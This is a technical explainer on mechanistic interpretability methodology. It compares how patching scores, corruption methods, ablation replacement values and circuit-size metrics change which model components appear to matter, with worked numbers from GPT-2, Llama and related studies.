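The same patch can get different scores from logit differences and from probabilities. If a model has only two possible answers, and the logit difference is 6 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the patch restores 3/6 of the difference and scores 0.50. The right answer's probabilities in these runs are 99.8%, 50% and 95.3%, which give a score of about 0.91 with the same formula.

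The gap between the two scales depends on the corrupted input. If the corrupted prompt makes the model as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one, the logit difference starts at −6.

| Corrupted | Patched | Score in logits | Score in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| −6 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| −6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −6 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

In the last three rows, each additional 3 logits adds 0.25 to the logit score, while the probability score rises by 0.05 for the first 3 logits and 0.45 for the next 3. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits because a component shifts the logit difference by roughly the same amount regardless of the starting difference.

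### Swapped words or random noise?

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". The other keeps the words but adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Meng and colleagues introduced this second method in 2022.

Zhang and Nanda first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, patching the MLPs at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped words. Across different numbers of patched layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), swapping gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four, and on multiplication the two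 methods nearly agreed. So results from one method can't be converted into results from the other with a fixed correction.

They also patched every attention head in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. In the flowers prompt, the corruption would replace the second "John" with "Mary" or add noise to it. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table names heads by layer and number, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

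| Corruption | Score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swapped name | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
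| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 appear in every row. Head 9.9, a name mover, which copies the right name to the end of the sentence, is missing from the two rows that combine noise with probability or KL divergence. Head 0.10 appears harmful in those two rows, although Wang and colleagues found that it helps by detecting the repeated name.

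Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms instead of only removing the information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they split it between the two names, 26% to 21%. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally direct the name movers away from the repeated name, which recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). These results are fairly strong evidence for their explanation, though they come from one task in one small model.

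They recommend swapping words whenever possible. It requires a similar word with the same number of tokens, which doesn't always exist.

### The noise level is a dose

Like a steering vector, noise has a strength. Zhang and Nanda set its standard deviation to three times that of the embeddings. If the embedding entries average about zero, the noise vector is about three times as long as the embedding it is added to, which is a displacement ρ of 3 in the terms used for steering. Because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, adding it turns the embedding by about 72 degrees.

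With too little noise, the model still answers correctly, so the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ and the score's denominator approaches zero. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can happen at a noise level only slightly below the one used in the original 2022 work. Too much noise may stop the model from processing the text normally, and restoring a single component can't fix that.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested how much this matters in an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a certain nine-token Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the phrase's embeddings either with Gaussian noise or with the embeddings of common English words such as "the". Zhang and Nanda also used Gaussian noise, but they added it to the embeddings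 instead of replacing them, and used three standard deviations instead of one. Even at one standard deviation, the noise made the model write things like repeated characters and fragments of code in six of ten test cases.

On the same 30 prompts, restoring the residual stream at the last token after layer 3 recovered 1% of the preference for French when the input was corrupted with noise and 47% when it was corrupted with neutral words. The two results differed by at most about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31.

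The baseline explains some of the difference at layer 3. The median logit difference between French and English words was 5.5 with the Latin phrase intact, compared with about −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words. If the patched run had given the same logit difference in both cases, replacing the noise baseline with the neutral-word one would have raised the score from 1% to about 20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the rest to noise damaging the other positions, which heads in the next few layers still read.

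They conclude that all their claims about the circuit's structure hold under both methods, including that the signal reaches the last position mainly around layers 4 and 5. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the result for neutral words, where almost half of the recovery was already possible at layer 3.

### Probability can hide harmful components

Head 11.10 lowers the right name's logit, but it is missing from the row of the table that combines swapped names with probability. The reason is arithmetic. A probability can't fall below zero, so

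patched probability − corrupted probability ≥ −corrupted probability

After the swap, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, but detection required a drop of about 2.7. With noise, the corrupted probability was 13%, so it could fall far enough for the head to be detected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original name's probability was only 0.05%. Probability then detected neither of the two harmful heads, but the logit difference still detected them.

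On factual recall, the choice of score changed which tokens seemed to matter most. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the input with noise, this ratio was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logits, so the last token seemed to matter more than the middle tokens by the first score and less by the second. When they swapped words instead, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token seemed to matter more by both scores.

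The scoring metric can even reverse the sign of a head's measured effect. In a third task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise, head 6.1 was among the helpful heads if they scored probability and among the harmful ones if they scored logits.

Part of the reason may be that their logit score for this task was the sum of the logits for all later years minus the sum for all earlier years. With 1745 as the starting year, there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so a head that raised every year's logit by 1 would raise the score by 9 without making later years more likely than earlier ones. Averaging the logits within each group, as Kulumba and colleagues do with French and English words, avoids this.

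Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can give a patch credit for breaking the model. Suppose the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so badly that every token becomes equally likely. The logit difference is then 0, and the patch scores 0.50 although it restored nothing. The probability of the right answer would be close to zero, which would reveal the damage. If the corrupted prompt leaves the model undecided between the answers, the logit difference is already about 0, so breaking the model doesn't raise the score. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the right and wrong answers separately and computing several scores, which takes little extra compute once the model has run.

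Researchers still use different metrics. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses logits because they vary more smoothly as the patch changes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses the difference between the two answers' probabilities for tasks where raw logits may mislead. This difference has a uniform scale, from −1 to 1, but it shrinks when other words become more likely, even if the ratio of the two answers' probabilities stays the same.

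### One layer or several at once?

The layer-16 peak in GPT-2 XL came from patching five layers together. When Zhang and Nanda patched one layer at a time, they found no strong peak in the middle layers, whichever corruption and score they used. They then added up the single-layer effects over each group of neighbouring layers and compared the total with the effect of patching the whole group at once. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, patching the group together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for groups of three, five and ten layers, respectively.

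Layers may do something together that none of them does alone. A joint patch also prevents corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers.

Scoring by probability can make the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects even if the layers don't interact. Suppose the corrupted logit difference is −4 and restoring each of five layers adds 1. Restoring any one layer raises the probability of the right answer by about 3 percentage points, so the five separate effects add up to about 15 points. Restoring all five together raises it by 71 points. In logits, the joint effect would equal the sum of the separate effects. Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% with both scores, so probability scoring can't fully explain it.

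In either case, the result describes the group of layers. A peak labelled "layer 16" may mean that layers 14 to 18 together can restore the answer, while layer 16 alone restores very little of it.

### What the corrupted input leaves unchanged

Patching finds only components that respond differently to the two prompts. In the flowers prompt, replacing the second "John" changes who receives the flowers. With this corruption, patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, five of the six combinations of corruption and score detected all three. But patching with this corruption missed the heads that direct the name movers away from the repeated name, several of which it had found with the first corruption.

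The two experiments therefore measure different things about the same sentence. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) goes further, stating that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. A benchmark competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes the corrupted input for every example, which allows a fair comparison between methods, but only on what those inputs test.

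Different corruptions don't always lead to different mechanisms. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used several kinds of corrupted input to find the components that detect repeated sequences in protein language models. The resulting circuits differed in size but shared a core set of components.

### Restoring and destroying the signal

Restoring and destroying a signal also give different results when components act one after another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding in a clean run destroys the answer, so corrupting components this way finds the whole circuit. Restoring components one at a time in a corrupted run finds only the neuron, because its restored activation already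 contains everything the earlier components contributed.

A high score for restoring a late component therefore doesn't mean the earlier ones are unimportant. Zhang and Nanda's comparison covers only this direction of patching.

Some researchers combine the two directions. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) swaps which run supplies the activation and which receives it, and averages the two scores. The average can hide the distinction that Heimersheim and Nanda consider important:

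| Role of the component | Score for restoring | Score for destroying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two, both needed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One of two, either enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contributes half of the effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here the score for destroying is the share of the clean behaviour that the corrupted activation removes. Reporting both scores would distinguish the three cases and take no extra work.

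In the study of the Latin phrase, using noise to corrupt the last position in a clean run removed more than 100% of the preference for French, while using neutral words removed about 95%. A value above 100% means the corrupted activation pushed the model further from French than corrupting the whole phrase did, so some of the measured effect came from the noise itself.

### How stable are the circuits?

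Researchers often combine thousands of patching scores into a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether the circuit stays the same when the data or the method changes slightly. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing later years, and matching verbs to their subjects.

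Patching every connection separately is slow, so the experiments mostly used edge attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that activation. The experiments on GPT-2 small also computed the exact effects. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the exact effect across prompts was about half its average. The variation in the estimates was often larger than their average.

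To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They changed the data in three ways: resampling the same examples with replacement, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. The average overlaps were 0.561, 0.790 and 0.799, respectively. The paraphrasing average leaves out the verb task, but the ranking is the same when all three averages cover the same five combinations of model and task (0.43, 0.75 and 0.80).

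An average overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of the same size share about 72% of their connections. But a score of 1.00 for GPT-2 small on the verb task raises that average, and the circuit there seems to have consisted of a single connection. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8, and GPT-2 small on the verb task is the only one of their eight combinations that meets this threshold.

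Oddly, resampling led to less stable circuits than new data did. The circuits for indirect objects in the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs after resampling, but on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the two tests may also have differed in their data or settings.

Changing the method could produce almost entirely different circuits. On the task about later years, two versions of the circuit for the instruction-tuned Llama model had an overlap of 0.086. One had 10 connections and the other 28, so they shared three of 35 distinct connections. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been 0.36. Another version had 16 connections, all of them in the larger circuit, but the overlap was still only 0.571. A low overlap can therefore reflect disagreement about which connections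 matter, how many to keep, or both.

All three of these circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so this error rate gives little reason to prefer one over another. For indirect objects in the same model, the error was 69% or more with every method. When circuits mostly fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, low overlap between them is weak evidence about whether the model has a stable mechanism.

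Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small with noise at nine levels from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between two circuits varied most from pair to pair when the noise level was about 0.2. They see this as evidence that a circuit depends on the size of the corruption, since small and large changes to an input may pass through different components. They give the levels as plain numbers, so a reader would need the standard deviation of the embeddings to compare them with Zhang and Nanda's noise.

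Some connections still appear under most of these changes. Searches with many combinations of settings found 330 circuits in GPT-2 small for the task about later years. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in any of them, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### Dividing by the effect of patching all remaining layers

Researchers usually divide a patching effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) instead divides by the gain from a large patch, which puts steering and patching on one scale.

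Their clean prompts contained ten correct examples of a task, and their corrupted prompts contained the same examples with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate English words into Spanish. For the reference, they replaced the residual stream at the last prompt token with its clean version after the tested layer and every later one. They measured the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, and divided averages over 64 prompts:

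normalised effect = average gain from the intervention / average gain from the all-layer patch

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation at all remaining layers | 1 (4.41 nats) | 1 (2.64 nats) |
| Clean activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at the tuned strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

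Dividing by the reference gain lets readers compare interventions within a model and see how much of the achievable gain each produces in different models. It can also change which model ranks higher. Steering produced a larger share of the reference gain in Llama, but the gain in nats was slightly larger in Qwen (about 2.4, compared with 2.2 in Llama). Shih and colleagues report the reference gains, so readers can make either comparison.

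The interventions still differ in size. The tuned steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between clean and corrupted activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The one-layer patch changed the activations only by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, and it had almost no effect. Steering at that length also did almost nothing.

The all-layer patch is also closer to the usual denominator than it sounds. After the last layer, the patched vector is the same as in the clean run, so the model predicts the first answer token exactly as it would after the clean prompt. The two denominators can still differ because Shih and colleagues score the complete answer, including its end token, and the model can attend to the shuffled examples when it predicts the later tokens. A steering vector can score above this reference, because it can push the model further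 toward the right answer than the clean activations do.

The ratio of steering's gain to a reference patch's gain becomes unstable when the reference gain is close to zero, as do the prompt-by-prompt faithfulness scores of Miller and colleagues. Suppose the reference patch gains 4 nats on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while steering gains 2 and 0.4. Dividing the average gains gives 0.59. Dividing on each prompt first gives 0.5 and 4, which average 2.25 because the second prompt dominates. Shih and colleagues avoid this by averaging first, and their average reference gain stayed positive in all 2,000 bootstrap resamples. If it had been near zero, their ratio would have been unstable too.

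Researchers who divide prompt by prompt also need to guard against small denominators. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that read values from bar charts, reports that no example had a denominator below one millionth. This rules out division by zero, but a denominator of 0.01 would still multiply small fluctuations by 100. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) has an average denominator of 10 to 13 logits, well above zero, but uses it only as a unit of scale, so a score of 1 there doesn't mean full recovery.

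*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids the division by counting how often the patched model ranks the right text above the wrong one. That score is always between 0 and 1, but changes too small to alter the ranking don't affect it. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs on one task. The result applies only to prompts where the corruption made a clear difference.

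## How does the replacement value change an ablation result?

An ablation has to replace the activation it removes, because a transformer has no built-in "off" value for a component. Researchers mostly use zero, an average, an activation from another prompt, or a learned constant. The choice matters much more when an experiment keeps a small circuit and replaces the rest of the model than when it replaces only the circuit.

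### Four replacement values

Suppose one attention head contributes two pieces of information in the flowers prompt: that the next word is a name, and that the name is Mary.

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Both pieces | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a set of reference prompts | The specific name | Whatever the reference prompts share, such as that a name comes next |
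| Resample ablation | The head's output on another prompt | The specific name | That a name comes next, plus a misleading hint about which one |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the model the lowest average loss | Everything that depends on the prompt | Whatever fixed value helps the later layers most |

Resample ablation is the same operation as patching in a corrupted activation.

A simple case shows how far apart the methods can be. Suppose the component's output is a single number with average μ and standard deviation σ, and the model's loss rises by the squared distance between the original output and its replacement. The average increase in loss is then

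zero: σ² + μ²

mean: σ²

resample: 2σ²

Suppose a component's output has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 across prompts. The expected squared change in that output is 104 under zero ablation, 4 under mean ablation and 8 when the output is replaced with one from another randomly chosen prompt. The later layers lose the same information about the prompt in all three cases, but zero ablation makes the component look 26 times as important as mean ablation does.

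Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the fourth method to remove this excess. They replace the output with

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss

and prove that no other replacement that ignores the prompt gives a smaller increase. The argument is short. A random replacement has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses for the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. They attribute the excess under other methods to "spoofing", meaning that the replacement misleads the later layers as well as withholding information. In the example, the best constant is the mean, so spoofing accounts for 100 of the 104 under zero ablation and 4 of the 8 under resampling.

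Real losses are not quadratic, so the best constant replacement value can differ from the mean. It has no formula, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, starts the search from the mean and runs it for up to 1,000 steps.

Optimal ablation is the most lenient of the four methods, which isn't always what a researcher wants. If every prompt in the dataset requires a name, a constant that favours names can substitute for a component that normally detects that a name is needed, and the component would then look unimportant.

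### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues use to describe a test of a circuit. The others are the units into which researchers divide the model, whether they replace whole units (nodes), connections (edges) or complete paths, which token positions they change, whether they destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether they do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. The seven earlier papers they compared made these choices:

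| Subject of the paper | Units | What is replaced | Value | Token positions | Direction and set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean run | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Clean run | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| Indirect objects | Heads | Nodes (paths in the search) | Mean | Specific | Ablate the rest |
| Automated circuit discovery | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted run | All | Ablate the rest |
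| Python docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Clean run | All (specific in the search) | Restore the circuit |
| Later years | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted run | All | Ablate the rest |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted run | Specific | Ablate the rest |

The last two papers differ only in token positions. The difference in the last column matters more than it may seem. Both approaches test whether the circuit can reproduce the full model's answer, but restoring the circuit in a corrupted run lets clean information leave the circuit through connections that aren't part of it. Ablating everything else in a clean run is a stricter test because it confines that information to the circuit.

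Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation choices for the indirect-object circuit, which had scored 87% when Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside it with averages. The score rose when they cut connections instead of heads, and fell when they replaced activations at every token position. It was lower with resampling than with means, though this difference was statistically clear only for heads, not for connections. The score was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first, as the flowers prompt does, and it rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

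The squared-loss example suggests why the number of prompts matters. An average over n prompts still contains traces of their particular names, and the expected increase in loss is

σ²(1 + 1/n)

Replacing an activation with its mean over n prompts is resample ablation when n = 1 and ideal mean ablation when n is very large. Wang and colleagues used around seven prompts per template, which would make the increase in loss about 14% larger than under ideal mean ablation. A paper that reports "mean ablation" should therefore also give the number of prompts averaged.

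### A model whose correct circuit depends on the ablation

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell which score is right. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from written instructions. One outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

In the compiled model, the attention head in the second layer uses its connection from the input only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the model still works. Zero ablation erases the information, and the model fails. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but can be left out under resampling, even though the researchers know exactly how the model works.

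The choice of replacement value had already affected a comparison of methods. An earlier study tested three algorithms that search for circuits by resampling, or by an approximation to it, but graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires. None fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit, and had all three work with connections, each recovered it perfectly.

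They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For indirect objects, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the choice between names. This is convincing for the compiled model, where the two circuits correspond to two clear questions. In a trained model, zero ablation also pushes activations to values that the later layers may never have encountered, so a failure under zero ablation doesn't prove that the removed part supplied something the task needs.

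The term "mean ablation" can also leave unclear whether the mean is taken separately at each token position or over all positions. In this example, a separate mean for each position keeps the positional information, while a single mean over all positions would erase it.

### Divide first or average first?

Wang and colleagues' 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. For two prompts on which the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, this ratio is 2/2.25, or about 89%.

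| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 89% if one averages first, 137.5% if one divides first |

Averaging first weights each prompt's percentage by the full model's logit difference on that prompt, so prompt 1 gets 4/4.5, or 89%, of the weight. Dividing first weights both prompts equally.

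Averaging first is usually safer because it limits the influence of small denominators, but it can hide large errors on individual prompts. The 89% looks like a small shortfall, even though the circuit misses by 25 percentage points on one prompt and by 100 on the other. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average. For the indirect-object circuit, they found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

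### Keeping a circuit and removing it

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, September 2026) compared three replacement values on the same components of a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Oskin divided the model into 46,080 components, each a single MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. For each prediction, a small set of these components contributed most to the chosen token.

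| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes when researchers replace the set | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Prediction survives when they replace everything else | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The result of the first test varied by seven percentage points and that of the second by 30. In relative terms, the set looks 11 times as good at preserving the prediction under zero ablation as under resampling.

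Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the token it outputs. In this model, the push away was typically about 20 times as large as the net push toward the token. Replacing everything outside the set with zeros removes that push away, so the few remaining parts can easily produce the token. Even an empty set can produce it. In a related test, Oskin zeroed every part at that position, and the model still gave the same token for 12% of predictions. Oskin excluded those predictions from that analysis.

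Resampling may bias the result in the other direction. If nearly all of the parts come from another prompt, together they push toward that prompt's answer, and a few dozen parts have to overcome them. So the 3% may understate the set's sufficiency as much as the 33% overstates it. In another of Oskin's experiments, a search for the smallest set that preserved the prediction found a median of 16 parts against a background of zeros and 18 against a background that imitated what each layer normally passes on. Small sufficient sets therefore exist under both backgrounds, but they aren't simply the largest contributors, so finding them takes a search.

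*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast. The study looked for the attention heads that two small Llama models use to classify sentiment in Indonesian languages. Its main tests used mean ablation. With zero ablation instead, accuracy with only the selected heads left intact was more variable, but removing those heads still did more damage on average than removing any of the comparison sets.

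Their main results also show that a keep-only score can be high without being informative. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the selected heads preserved 103% of the full accuracy on Buginese, but random heads from outside the circuit preserved 88%. Removing the selected and random heads lowered accuracy by 17% and 2%, respectively, which separates the two sets more clearly.

The number of replaced parts probably explains much of the contrast. A removal test replaces only the circuit, which is usually small, while a keep-only test replaces nearly everything else, so many more small mismatches can add up. Consistent with this, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that circuits that still worked when the ablation method changed generally kept most of the model's connections. Its circuits for completing Python documentation were built to work under resampling. Under mean ablation, one of them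 still had an accuracy of 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B, but circuits for the same task scored 0.00 in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B.

Changing the replacement value can also make small differences between circuits disappear. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits worked slightly better on the range of inputs they came from than on other ranges. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished or reversed under zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. Zero ablation is weaker evidence for this in the larger models, because their circuits' accuracy fell to 0.5% or less when the researchers cut individual connections, which left little room for an advantage. The smallest model's circuits kept accuracies of 13% to 61% on other ranges,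 so its result is more informative.

### A rerun with mean ablation

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested the stability of removal results more broadly, on six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They searched for circuits with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and built them from either whole components (attention heads and MLPs) or individual MLP neurons.

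necessity = (accuracy after removing a random set − accuracy after removing the circuit) / original accuracy

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits

The random set has the same size and mix of component types as the circuit, so necessity doesn't count damage that removing any set of that size would cause. Li and Subramani first replaced activations with zeros, then repeated the experiments with averages over corrupted prompts.

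| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Their main conclusion holds under both methods. Circuits made of whole components are mostly not specific to a task, since removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific. For component circuits, the search method affected necessity far more than the replacement value did. Changing from EAP-IG to RelP lowered necessity from 0.56 to 0.11, while changing from zero to mean ablation raised it by only 0.03.

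Individual results are less stable than the averages. Switching to mean ablation raised the specificity gap for EAP-IG neuron circuits in Llama 3.2 3B from 19.9 to 32.2 points. A reader comparing this model with another that was ablated differently could easily mistake the effect of the method for a difference between the models.

All of these measurements come from removing circuits, so they agree with Oskin's first test but don't show that a score from keeping only the circuit would have been equally stable.

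### When other components take over

Ablation can understate what a component does even when every replacement value gives the same result, because later parts of the model can compensate for the ablated part. This is called self-repair. The standard example is Wang and colleagues' name movers. Removing all of them reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, traced how GPT-2 small compensates for ablated heads. When they set the three name movers to zero, the logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups were responsible for much of the repair.

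Like any component whose job another can do, such a backup looks unimportant when researchers remove it alone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much a head's effect grows once the main heads are gone:

growth = effect of removing the head without the main heads − effect of removing it with them

They ranked the other 141 heads by this growth and checked whether the eight known backups were near the top. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average. The Gaussian replacement is random noise with the same mean and spread as the head's normal activations.

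| Ranking by | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth after removing the main heads | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

In this one circuit, the second ranking does better with every replacement value, but its advantage falls from 0.34 with zeros to 0.22 with means. Ranking heads by their individual effects is quite sensitive to the replacement value, perhaps because a backup head's effect is small while the main heads are working, so any disturbance from the replacement is large by comparison.

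Self-repair can also make an ablation's effect smaller than the sum of what the removed components write toward an answer. In Oskin's model, removing the largest contributors lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components. Normalisation may account for some of it, because removing components reduces the residual stream's norm, and the final normalisation then scales up everything left, including that logit. Oskin recommends scoring the gap between the token's logit and its closest competitor's instead. In some other models, the raw logit and this gap moved in opposite directions up to 45% of the time.

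In GPT-2 small, normalisation doesn't seem to be the main source of the backup signal. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation factors at their original values, the backups retained about 80% of their growth, and the ranking score under zero ablation rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

If removing a component has little effect, researchers can remove its suspected backups along with it, or hold them at their original outputs, to find out whether the component does little or other components compensated for its removal.

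### Scores that cover every circuit size

A faithfulness score also depends on how large the circuit is, and a researcher can usually raise it by adding more components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give its faithfulness formula, which has the same form as the normalised patching score:

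f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and in the "empty circuit" the benchmark has replaced every component's activation with its activation from a corrupted prompt. This baseline alone can change a score. If the empty indirect-object circuit had a logit difference of −3.56, the negative of the full model's, then Wang and colleagues' circuit, at 3.10, would score 94% instead of 87%. In Arora and colleagues' version of the formula, the benchmark also divides on each example before averaging. That order gave 137.5% in the two-prompt example.

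*MIB* turns the ten values into two scores, both of them areas under or around a curve. With k as the share of the model in the circuit,

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD stands for integrated circuit-model distance, and 0 is best. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A circuit with f = 2 at half the sizes and f = 0 at the other half would also have a CPR of 1, but its CMD would be 1. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, CPR suits finding the components that make the model do well, while CMD suits explaining everything the model does on a task, including its mistakes.

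CPR and CMD can disagree sharply. Arora and colleagues lead the benchmark's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. A CPR of 5.6 means that their circuits prefer the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the full model does, not that they are nearly three times as faithful as the next entry's. Their CMD must then be at least 5.6 − 1 = 4.6. Components added in random order would get about 0.75, if f stays near zero until half of the model is included and then rises steadily to 1. The method with the best CPR would therefore have a worse CMD than random ordering. Arora and colleagues trained their method to make the logit difference as large as possible, so this isn't a defect of the method.

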